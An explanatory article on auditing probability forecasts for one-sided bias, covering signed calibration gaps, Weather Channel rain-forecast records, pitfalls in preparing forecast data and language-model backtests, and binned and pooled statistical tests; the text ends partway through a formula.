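# Detecting One-Sided Bias in Probability Forecasts with Binned Calibration Tests

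## What calibration and one-sided bias mean

A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 100% to an event that will either happen or not, such as rain in Chicago this afternoon, a heart attack within ten years, or a strike before June. One outcome can almost never show that the number was wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen about one time in five. A long record can show that forecasts were too low, for example if it rained on half of the days with a 20% forecast. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For a calibrated forecaster, whether a person, a weather service or a statistical model, the event happens on about 10% of the occasions with a 10% forecast, about 70% of those with a 70% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses.

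A forecaster overpredicts an event when their probabilities for it are too high, and underpredicts it when they are too low. If the error has the same sign across most of the probability range, the forecaster has a one-sided bias, or directional miscalibration. The direction of the bias depends on how the event is worded. Overpredicting "the bridge opens on time" is the same as underpredicting "the bridge opens late", so an auditor has to word the event one way and keep to it.

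Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, distinguish a strong and a weak form of calibration. Auto-calibration requires that whenever the forecast is p, the event's probability is p. Marginal calibration requires only that the average forecast equal the overall frequency of the event. The strong form implies the weak one, but not the reverse. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one. The average forecast is 50%, which matches the frequency of rain, but every forecast is badly off. For events with only two outcomes, an auditor can check the strong form directly by looking at each forecast level separately.

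### Bins and signed gaps

Checking calibration requires grouping forecasts, because few records contain enough forecasts of exactly 23% to estimate how often such events happen. A bin, or bucket, is a group of forecasts with similar probabilities, such as those from 20% to 30%. Its observed frequency is the share of its forecasts whose event happened. The signed gap is the bin's mean forecast minus its observed frequency, so a positive gap means the forecasts were too high on average. If a bin has 200 forecasts averaging 24% and 30 of the events happened, the observed frequency is 15% and the signed gap is +9 percentage points.

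Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, also subtract the observed figure from the forecast probability. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, and Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, subtract in the opposite order, so a positive difference in their work means the probabilities were too low.

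A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal have a positive signed gap, and a one-sided bias appears as a run of points on the same side. Bins with few forecasts can fall well off the diagonal by chance.

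People often want one number instead of a picture, and the usual choice is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average size of the bin gaps, with their signs removed and each bin weighted by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean forecast_b − observed frequency_b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N the number in the whole record. Taking the absolute value throws the direction away. Here are three invented forecasters, each with 100 forecasts at 20%, 100 at 50% and 100 at 80%.

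| Forecast | Observed, forecaster A | Observed, forecaster B | Observed, forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| **ECE** | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Average signed gap** | +10 points | −10 points | 0 |

Forecaster A overpredicts in every bin and B underpredicts in every bin, but they have the same ECE because it ignores the sign of each bin's error. Keeping the signs distinguishes A from B, but it gives a total of zero for C, whose forecasts are 15 points too low at one end and 15 too high at the other. The signed sum always equals the mean forecast minus the overall frequency, however the auditor draws the bins. Seligmann and colleagues found that such cancellation was rare among the image and text models they tested, most of which erred in one direction for nearly all predictions. They still report both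 the signed and unsigned versions, and Sumler and colleagues also think the signed figure should not be used alone.

### Too high and too extreme

Overprediction is a one-sided bias and is easy to confuse with overconfidence, which is not one-sided. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too high when they are above 50% and too low when they are below it. An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too close to 50%. The table gives four small calibration curves, also invented, as the observed frequency that follows each forecast.

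| Forecast | Too high everywhere | Too low everywhere | Too extreme | Too timid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 21% | 3% |
| 30% | 18% | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% | 79% | 97% |

Forecasts that are too high everywhere and forecasts that are too extreme look alike in the top half of the range. In both columns, events forecast at 90% happen about 80% of the time. The columns differ at the bottom, where events forecast at 10% happen 5% of the time when forecasts are too high everywhere and 21% of the time when they are too extreme.

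The columns come from a simple recipe on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1−p)): zero at 50%, negative below, positive above. Subtracting 0.7 from each forecast's log-odds gives the frequencies under "too high everywhere", and adding 0.7 gives those under "too low everywhere". Multiplying by 0.6 gives "too extreme" and by 1.6 "too timid". Medical statisticians run the recipe backwards, fitting a line to real outcomes. The version in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, a 2026 paper, is

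log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast

with α = 0 and β = 1 for a calibrated model. A negative intercept α suggests overprediction (here too the sign runs backwards), and a slope β below 1 suggests overconfidence.

Real forecasters can have both faults. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, built on 5,677 patients in Europe and America, that predicts obstructive coronary artery disease in people with chest pain. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predicted risks were generally too high and too spread out.

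The terminology varies as much as the signs do. Van Calster and colleagues call a risk estimate too modest when it is too close to the disease's prevalence, which may be far from 50%. Sumler and colleagues call any point above the diagonal underconfident. That label fits at a forecast of 70% but misleads at 10%, because it implies that the forecast is too close to 50%, when a 10% forecast for something that happens 21% of the time is too far from 50%.

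### Calibration is not accuracy

In Bickel and Kim's record, precipitation followed 18% of The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts. This overall frequency is the base rate. A forecaster who had said 18% every day, in both Phoenix and Seattle, would have been calibrated over the whole record but wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack sharpness, meaning they don't move towards 0 or 100% when the evidence allows it.

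The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). It reflects both qualities, and lower is better. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.148. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts scored 0.095, about 36% better, despite a marked bias. A model can also be perfectly accurate but poorly calibrated. Sumler and colleagues give the example of one that always puts 60% on its answer and is always right.

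### What a test adds

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show gaps by chance. If the forecaster says 20% on twenty occasions, four events should occur on average, but two or six will occur quite often. A statistical test helps an auditor judge whether a gap is larger than luck would plausibly produce. The auditor assumes that the forecasts are calibrated and calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the record. This probability is the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 means that a calibrated forecaster would show a gap at least this large one time in a hundred, not that there is a 1% chance that the forecaster is calibrated. Auditors usually fix a threshold in advance, often 0.05 or 0.01, and take a p-value below it as evidence of miscalibration. The test's power is the probability that the p-value will fall below the threshold when there is a bias of a given size.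 If the power is low, passing the test is weak evidence of calibration.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

For example, Bickel and Kim copied forecasts from The Weather Channel's website every day from November 2004 to January 2006 and compared them with hourly precipitation records at 42 places across the United States. The 17,338 same-day forecasts gave an average precipitation probability of 23.2%, but precipitation occurred 18.0% of the time, a signed gap of +5.2 points. In the warm season, the gap was +8.6 points.

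The channel gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, more often than any other value, and it rained on 5.5% of those days. If these forecasts had been calibrated, about 986 of the days would have been wet, but only about 271 were. The difference of about 715 is roughly four fifths of the excess of expected over actual wet days in the entire same-day record.

Bickel and Kim's test draws an interval around each forecast value f that should contain the observed frequency 99% of the time if the forecasts are calibrated. The interval is f ± 2.576 × √(f(1−f)/N), where N is the number of forecasts in the bin. For the 20% bin, which has 4,930 forecasts, it runs from about 18.5% to 21.5%, far above the observed frequency of 5.5%. The formula assumes the forecasts are independent, but one storm can bring rain to several cities. This hardly matters with a gap this large. Even if the 4,930 forecasts carried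 no more information than 100 independent ones, the interval would run from about 10% to 30%, which still excludes 5.5%.

Forecasts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100% failed the test, and those from 40 to 90% passed. The bias therefore covered only the lower part of the scale, but about four fifths of the same-day forecasts were at 30% or below. (A forecast of 0% can only err by being too low, and a single wet day is enough to make it fail.)

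Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise on nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The University of Texas at Austin's *What's the chance of rain?* tabulates part of that record bin by bin. These are The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the central United States in the cool season:

| Forecast | Observed frequency | Signed gap (points) |
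|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | −2 |
| 10% | 4% | +6 |
| 20% | 10% | +10 |
| 30% | 21% | +9 |
| 40% | 42% | −2 |
| 50% | 52% | −2 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 78% | −8 |
| 80% | 82% | −2 |
| 90% | 94% | −4 |
| 100% | 93% | +7 |

Forecasts in the low-probability bins were still too high. Nationally, the channel's average next-day gap fell from +6.4 points in the earlier record to +0.6 in the warm season, but rose from +1.4 to +3.2 in the cool season. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were now slightly too low.

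Bickel and Kim suspect that the editing software explains why a forecast of 20% came to mean a 5% chance. The channel's meteorologists edited a verbal description instead of the probability, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for instance. An algorithm then found the smallest change in the underlying weather variables that would fit the new words. Anything below 29% counted as dry, so the tool seems to have treated all the dry probabilities as nearly the same. This would also explain why 10% forecasts were oddly scarce.

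The statistician and writer Nate Silver gives a less innocent explanation. In a passage reprinted in Curry (2012), *the weatherman is not a moron*, he attributes the bias to the audience, because people forgive a forecast of rain that turns into a nice day but not unexpected rain that ruins a picnic. He quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, who had also explained the forecasting procedure to Bickel and Kim. In an extract from his book *The Signal and the Noise* on the economics website Econlib, Silver says the wet bias of commercial forecasts is probably deliberate. Both explanations fit a bias concentrated at low probabilities, and neither account tests one against the other.

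Rain forecasts can also be too low. Bickel and colleagues found that the National Weather Service's warm-season forecasts for three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but precipitation followed 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the service does not display a 0% chance and seldom displays 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%, which lowers the average.

### Why the direction matters

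The direction of a forecast's bias matters because the two kinds of error usually do different amounts of harm. Underpredicting a harmful event leaves people unprepared, while overpredicting it wastes money and attention and may eventually lead people to stop listening. Suppose a shopkeeper can put up flood barriers for $10,000 and would otherwise lose $100,000 in a flood. The barriers are worth buying whenever the chance of flooding is above 10%. If the forecast is 6% and the true chance is 30%, the shopkeeper doesn't put them up and is worse off by $20,000 on average. If the forecast is 30% and the true chance is 6%, the error is still 24 points, but the shopkeeper puts up barriers that aren't worth their price and is worse off by only $4,000 on average.

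Overpredicting risk can lead to unnecessary treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients by risk slightly better than QRISK2–2011, but it overpredicted their risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2–2011.

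A penalty for overconfidence does not capture this kind of difference. Sumler and colleagues propose a metric that punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. They argue that a model judging whether a plane can land safely is better off unsure than confidently wrong. But their formula penalizes a 90% forecast when the event doesn't happen as much as a 10% forecast when it does, even though the shopkeeper would waste an afternoon on the barriers in the first case and have a flooded shop in the second.

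Leaning towards the less harmful error, as Silver thinks the television forecasters did, is a problem because the harm differs from one user to the next. A picnicker may be glad of an exaggerated chance of rain, while a farmer who puts off irrigating because of it loses part of a crop. With calibrated probabilities, each of them can choose a threshold for acting based on the harm each error would do them.

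## Preparing the forecast record and choosing the bins

Bickel and Kim's record needed little preparation, because every forecast was for precipitation on a named day and the outcome was known by the next morning. Forecasts about wars, product launches or safety incidents have mixed wordings, distant deadlines and disputed outcomes, so an auditor has to clean up the record before running any test. A careless choice at this stage can make a calibrated forecaster look biased or hide a real bias.

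### Stating every event in one direction

A "yes" can mean success (the project finishes on time), harm (the dam fails) or only change (the minister resigns). A forecaster whose probabilities of "yes" are too high is too optimistic on the first kind of question, too alarmed on the second and too ready to expect change on the third.

Mixing questions about success with questions about failure can hide a bias. Suppose an optimist gives 100 projects a 60% chance of succeeding and another 100 projects a 40% chance of failing, and half of each group succeed. If the auditor counts every "yes" as the event, the forecasts average 50%, half of the events happen, and the signed gap is zero. If the auditor restates the 40% chances of failure as 60% chances of success, the gap is +10 points. But restating can also hide a bias. A forecaster who gives "yes" too low a probability might put success at 40%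 in the first group and failure at 40% in the second. Counting "yes" as the event then gives a gap of −10 points, while restating everything as success gives zero. The auditor should choose the direction that matters to the people using the forecasts, and keep the original wording in a separate column so that they can also test for bias toward "yes" or "no".

Language models can lean towards success or towards a particular answer, such as "no". In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in the same 60 scenarios. Fourteen of the models leaned towards success. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but a model might give a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. If 70% of such startups succeed, an audit of the success questions would find no gap, while an audit of the failure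 questions would find forecasts 15 points too low. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question. That study tested plain answers rather than probabilities, but its result is a reason to record what "yes" meant in each question.

Restating a forecast means replacing p with 100% − p and swapping the outcome. This differs from folding every forecast into confidence in the more likely outcome, which discards the direction.

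### Waiting for the deadline

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. These can resolve "yes" on any day up to the deadline but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 20% chance of happening within the year, with the risk spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 10 or 11 of the events will have happened, and none of the other questions will have resolved. An auditor who downloads the resolved questions that day will find only 20% forecasts for events that happened, and a signed gap of −80 points. The gap disappears at the end of December, when the remaining 80 or so questions resolve "no".

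Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated this with 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew each event's exact probability of happening by its deadline, then checked calibration at ten points in time. The forecasts looked too low at the first nine and matched the observed frequencies only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

The distortion is smaller in a real record, because most deadlines have usually passed. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, had deadlines that had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, which is enough to hide a small overprediction.

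The bias runs the other way when a question can resolve early only as "no". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who saw in 2025 that the question had resolved could infer that the answer was "no".

Lehmann proposes keeping only the forecasts whose scheduled date has passed, even though this discards some known outcomes. Paleka and colleagues propose much the same rule, under which a question is used only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the audit. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, broke this rule, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036.

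Waiting for every question to resolve isn't always practical. In 2008 the U.S. Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California covering the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the 30-year chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Places that have been quiet so far can't count as "no" until 2038, so the forecasts resolved to date would suggest underprediction. Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk in such cases. In the example above, a 20% chance over the year becomes 10.6% by the end of June, and the auditor can compare that with the share of all 100 questions that have resolved "yes" by then. This fails if the events bunch near their deadlines, as votes on a budget often do. It's better to ask forecasters from the start for probabilities for several dates.

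### Choosing one forecast per question

A question that stays open for a year may collect hundreds of forecasts. Counting them all gives more weight to questions that stay open longer, and forecasts on the same question are far from independent. The simplest rule is to take one forecast per question, at a time set by the opening date or the scheduled deadline. The actual resolution date is a poor basis for choosing that time because it depends on the outcome.

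The table shows the results of applying different rules to the same 100 questions. The forecaster starts at 20%, lowers the probability as the year runs out, and is perfectly calibrated throughout. The auditor begins after the year is over.

| Forecasts the auditor uses | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1 July, questions still open | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0 |
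| One month before each question resolved | 3.6% | 18.5% | −14.9 |
| Average over each question's life | 11.4% | 20.0% | −8.6 |
| Opening day, without questions that resolved within three months | 20.0% | 15.4% | +4.6 |

In the third row, every question that ended in "no" has a forecast of about 2%, because only a month was left. Any higher forecast must come from a question that resolved early as "yes". The error in the last row is in the opposite direction because only questions whose event happened can resolve within three months.

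Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by setting five forecast dates for each question between its opening and its scheduled close, then dropping any that fell after it had resolved. For example, one question asked whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before May 2023. It opened on 17 April and resolved "yes" on 20 April, ten days before its scheduled close, so they dropped any forecast dates after 20 April. In one of the benchmarks in *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) instead spaced the five dates between the opening and the actual resolution. They told the model only the scheduled date, but the choice of forecasts still depends on the outcome. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing the model with market prices on the same dates than to finding the direction of a bias.

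The forum post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* has both problems. It reported that prices on Manifold, a prediction market that uses virtual money, were too high by about 8 points three days after a market opened, 6 points halfway to resolution and 1 point three days before resolution. But the analysis excluded markets that lasted less than a week and timed two of the three snapshots relative to the resolution date. After a reader pointed this out, the writer tried to use the scheduled closing dates instead, found that Manifold overwrites them when a market resolves early, and decided to hide the post. Some of the 8 points may be real, but the analysis can't show how much. An auditor who plans to use such a platform should copy the scheduled closing dates while the questions are still open.

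The source of the questions can also favour one outcome. Paleka and colleagues warn about questions that researchers write from news reports after the fact, because the news covers things that happened far more than things that didn't. Such a set can contain too many "yes" answers and make a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too low. Adding altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer balances the set, but many of these versions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

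Some questions never get a usable answer. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if it is too unclear what happened, and annuls it if a key assumption of the question turned out to be false. It scores neither. An annulled question has no outcome to compare with the forecast, so dropping it is reasonable. An ambiguous one may have a true answer that nobody could establish, and dropping it can shift the gap if those answers would mostly have gone one way. The auditor can find out how much this matters by counting all the ambiguous questions first as "yes" and then as "no". Suppose 200 forecasts average 30%, 48 of the events happened and 10 questions are ambiguous, with forecasts that also average 30%. Leaving them out gives a gap of +4.7 points. Counting them as "yes" gives +1, and counting them as "no" gives +6. (Wrong answers in the record are a separate problem, and a serious one when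 software assigns the outcomes.)

### Drawing the bins

Equal-width bins split the scale at regular steps, such as every 10 points. They are easy to read and to compare between forecasters, but some may be nearly empty. Equal-count bins put the same number of forecasts in each group, which makes the gaps about equally reliable, but one group may stretch from 15% to 90%. They also work poorly when many forecasts share the same round number. Forecasts of 20% made up more than a quarter of The Weather Channel's same-day record, enough to fill nearly three of ten equal-count bins. If a forecaster uses only a dozen or so values, each value can have its own bin, as in Bickel and Kim's audit.

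For rare events, a bin from 0 to 10% is often too wide. Suppose it holds 500 forecasts of 1%, followed by 15 events, and 500 forecasts of 8%, followed by 30. The forecasts add up to 45 expected events and 45 happened, so the signed gap is zero. But the events with a 1% forecast happened three times as often as forecast. Edges at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10%, roughly equal steps on a logarithmic scale, would separate the two groups. If near-certain events matter too, the auditor can mirror these edges at 90, 97, 99, 99.7 and 99.9%.

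Even a small change to the edges can change the verdict. Here is part of an invented record:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 17 |
| 30% | 100 | 22 |
| 35% | 100 | 36 |

An auditor who uses 10-point bins has to decide whether forecasts of exactly 30% go in the lower bin or the upper one, and the choice can change the result. Suppose they are grouped with the 35% forecasts. The average forecast in that bin is 32.5%, and 29% of its events happened, well within the 95% interval of 26 to 39% that chance allows. The 25% forecasts also pass, because 17% of their events happened, just inside their interval of 16.5 to 33.5%. If the 30% forecasts are grouped with the 25% forecasts instead, the average forecast in the lower bin is 27.5%, and 19.5% of its events happened. This is below the bin's interval of 21.3 to 33.7%, so the bin fails and the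 auditor reports overprediction.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, object to binned measures partly because the choice of bins is "fairly arbitrary" and lets analysts fudge their results, deliberately or not. When they calculated the calibration error of 32,768 artificial forecasts, it varied widely with the number of bins, and no number was clearly the right one. Wider bins average out more of the noise but can hide errors that differ within a bin. The right number of bins depends on how many forecasts there are.

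Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer to avoid bins. An auditor who uses them can at least fix the edges, and the rule for forecasts that fall on an edge, before seeing any outcomes, so that nobody can adjust the bins to get a preferred result. This also works for equal-count bins, because their edges depend only on the forecasts.

### Keeping foreknowledge out of backtests

A backtest asks a forecaster, usually a language model, to predict past events as though they were still to come. It saves months of waiting, but the model may already know what happened, from its training data or from a web search. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model this foreknowledge as a pull towards the outcome:

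forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (the forecast equals the outcome). If w is the same for every question, averaging both sides of the equation and subtracting the observed frequency shows that the leak multiplies the signed gap by (1 − w).

Suppose a model, without access to the outcomes, gives 30% to events that happen 20% of the time, so it overpredicts by 10 percentage points. With w at 0.5, each forecast moves halfway to its outcome, becoming 65% for events that happened and 15% for those that didn't. The average forecast is then 25%, which reduces the measured overprediction to 5 points. The bins are even more misleading. All the events at 65% happened and none of those at 15% did, so the model appears underconfident even though it overpredicts.

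A calibrated model can appear biased if leaks affect some outcomes more than others. News reports, for example, are more likely to reveal that something happened than that it didn't. Suppose a calibrated model gives 20% to every event, and leaks move its forecasts halfway to the outcome for events that happened (w = 0.5) but not at all for the rest (w = 0). Its forecasts then average 28%, so it appears to overpredict by 8 points.

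Search engines are a common source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for information on 393 resolved questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. One page that did so was a missile database, first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches. On 93 questions with a page that gave away the answer, a model's Brier score was 0.24 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.11 when it read the pages with the strongest leaks. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or a frozen, dated copy of the web.

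Filters catch many leaks but not all. In a sample of 10,000 search results that passed the filter in *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the cutoff. At that rate, if leaks were random, a model reading 50 results per question would see at least one leak on about half of the questions. The damage also depends on the model. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked, and removing every suspicious response barely changed their system's Brier score. With a different model, 17% of the news queries leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

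Knowledge from training is harder to remove. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but Paleka and colleagues treat it as a guideline. They recommend either leaving a margin of a few months after that date or using the model's release date instead. The release date is a firmer limit as long as the developer doesn't later add news to the model's system prompt.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff doesn't establish whether it had already seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older ones, a pattern that auditors usually take for a leak. This can happen without a leak because models know more about the period just after their training ends. Zhang and Stadie instead look for a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff, or compare the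 model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. Both methods measure how much a leak improves the score, but not what the signed gap would be without it. Using questions that are still open when the model answers them avoids the problem but requires waiting for the outcomes.

### Writing the protocol first

An auditor can guard against convenient choices by writing them down, with a date, before looking at any outcomes. For a language model's forecasts of safety incidents, the protocol might read:

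1. The event is "the incident happens by the deadline". Restate forecasts of "no incident" as 100% minus the forecast, and keep the original wording.
2. Include every question with a deadline in 2025, whatever day it resolved, and look up the answers to any that are overdue.
3. Use the first forecast on each question, provided the model made it at least 30 days before the deadline.
4. Drop annulled questions. Report the signed gap without the ambiguous ones, then with all of them as "yes" and all as "no".
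5. Put the bin edges at 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%. A forecast on an edge goes into the higher bin, except that 100% stays in the top one.
6. Leave out questions that opened before the model's release. In a backtest, give the model only pages archived before the forecast date.
7. Test for overprediction and underprediction alike, with a threshold of 0.01.
8. If any of these rules has to change later, report the result under both versions.

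## Testing whether the error runs in one direction

A forecaster's probabilities can be too high in every bin, but not by enough in any single bin to rule out chance. An auditor who tests the bins one by one may then miss a bias that a test of the total would find. The invented record below shows this problem in 200 forecasts that a project will finish on time, 40 at each of five probabilities.

| Forecast | Expected events | Events that happened | Signed gap (points) | z-score | p-value | 95% interval for the frequency |
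|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | +5 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 1–17% |
| 30% | 12 | 9 | +7.5 | 1.04 | 0.39 | 11–38% |
| 50% | 20 | 16 | +10 | 1.26 | 0.27 | 25–57% |
| 70% | 28 | 24 | +10 | 1.38 | 0.23 | 43–75% |
| 90% | 36 | 34 | +5 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 70–94% |
| **All** | **100** | **85** | **+7.5** | | | |

### Testing each bin

The p-values come from an exact binomial test, which needs only the number of forecasts in the bin and their probability. If 40 independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that none happens is 1.5%, that exactly one happens is 6.6% and that exactly two happen is 14.2%. The chance of two or fewer is therefore 22.3%. Doubling this, to allow for an equally surprising error in the other direction, gives the p-value of 0.45.

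The interval in the last column contains every true frequency that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. The z-score, a quicker approximation to the test, is the difference between the expected and actual numbers of events divided by √(n·p(1−p)), the typical size of a chance error in a bin of n forecasts. A calibrated forecaster gets a z-score beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

The forecast falls well inside the interval in every bin, so testing the bins separately gives no evidence of miscalibration. But all five gaps between forecast and observed frequency have the same sign. A calibrated forecaster making these 200 forecasts would miss on the same side in every bin in only about one record in forty.

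### Adding up the squared errors

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow introduced in 1980, combines the bins into one verdict. It squares each bin's z-score and adds up the squares:

1.11 + 1.07 + 1.60 + 1.90 + 1.11 = 6.8

The auditor compares the total with a chi-squared distribution, which describes how large such a sum gets by chance. The distribution depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of gaps that can vary independently. With five degrees of freedom, the sum averages 5 and exceeds 11.07 only 5% of the time. The total of 6.8 gives a p-value of about 0.24, so this test also does not detect the bias.

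The binned test misses the one-sided error because it squares the gaps, which discards their signs. Suppose 15 events had happened in the 30% bin instead of 9, and 32 in the 70% bin instead of 24. Two of the five gaps would then be negative and the total would be 99 events, almost exactly as forecast, but the statistic would still be 6.8. In the original record, 6.7 of the 6.8 comes from the part of the error that all five bins share. Tested alone, on one degree of freedom, that part would give a p-value of about 0.01. The binned test gives a higher p-value because it also allows for four other kinds of error, which the record hardly contains.

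Many textbooks and programs subtract two from the number of bins to get the degrees of freedom. This is right for a logistic regression checked on the data used to fit it, as in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026), because fitting pulls the probabilities towards the outcomes and shrinks the gaps. Forecasts made before the outcomes were known were not fitted to them. Ebrahim (2026) explains in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* that when nothing has been fitted to the test data, the test keeps one degree of freedom per bin. A program that wrongly used three degrees of freedom for the five-bin record would report a p-value of 0.08.

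### Testing the total

The pooled gap test keeps the signs. It adds up the differences first and standardises them once:

z = (sum of the forecasts − number of events) / √Σ p(1−p)

The sum under the square root runs over all 200 forecasts. The five bins contribute 3.6, 8.4, 10, 8.4 and 3.6, for a total of 34, so z is 15/√34, or 2.57. The two-sided p-value is about 0.01 (0.013 after correcting for event counts being whole numbers). The average gap is +7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about +2 to +13.

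Pooling helps because chance errors partly cancel across bins while a shared bias accumulates. The formula uses only the individual forecasts and the total number of events, so the test doesn't require bins. However, it assumes that outcomes are independent. If the projects came in groups of four with the same forecast, and each group succeeded or failed together, chance errors would be twice as large and z would fall to 1.29.

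Medical researchers often report the ratio of observed to expected events instead, here 85/100 or 0.85. Brentnall and Cuzick (2020), in *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, put an interval around this ratio by treating the number of cases as a Poisson count, a standard model for rare events. They state the assumption of rarity explicitly. For the five-bin record, the Poisson interval runs from 0.68 to 1.05, which includes 1, so the bias again goes undetected. The Poisson model ignores the factor 1−p, so it puts the variance of the total at 100 when it is actually 34. For events with a 1% chance, the two variances would be nearly equal.

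### How folding hides the bias

Some audits turn every forecast into confidence in the likelier answer, so that a 10% chance of finishing on time becomes 90% confidence that the project will be late. Folding the five-bin record gives:

| Confidence | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| 70% | 31 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 55 of 80 (69%) |

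After folding, the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated. Overprediction makes "yes" answers right less often than stated and "no" answers right more often, and folding averages the two. Folding also excludes the 50% forecasts, which have no likelier answer. Across the remaining 160, the forecaster expected 128 right answers and got 127. No test on the folded record can recover the bias, however many forecasts it contains, because folding discards the information about direction.

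### Testing for a shift and a tilt together

The pooled test can also miss errors that cancel across bins. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes agreement between the total forecast and the total number of events as a minimal "sanity check" that a poor forecaster can pass, though one who fails it is doing something wrong. Suppose the five bins had produced 9, 15, 20, 25 and 31 events. The total is 100, as forecast, so the pooled z-score is zero. But the 10% forecasts came true 22.5% of the time and the 90% forecasts 77.5% of the time, so the forecaster is overconfident at both ends.

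The Cox test, named after the statistician David Cox, looks for both errors. It uses the line introduced earlier, log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast. The auditor fits the line to the individual outcomes and tests whether α is 0 and β is 1. To measure the shift alone, the auditor holds β at 1 and fits only α. For the original record this gives −0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.10, which indicates overprediction. When both are free, the slope is 1.02, so there is no sign of a tilt. (With a free slope, α describes the error at a forecast of 50%. That makes it hard to interpret if nearly all the forecasts are below 10%.)

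Spiegelhalter's statistic, which David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986, looks for the tilt in a different way. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives it as

z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1−p)

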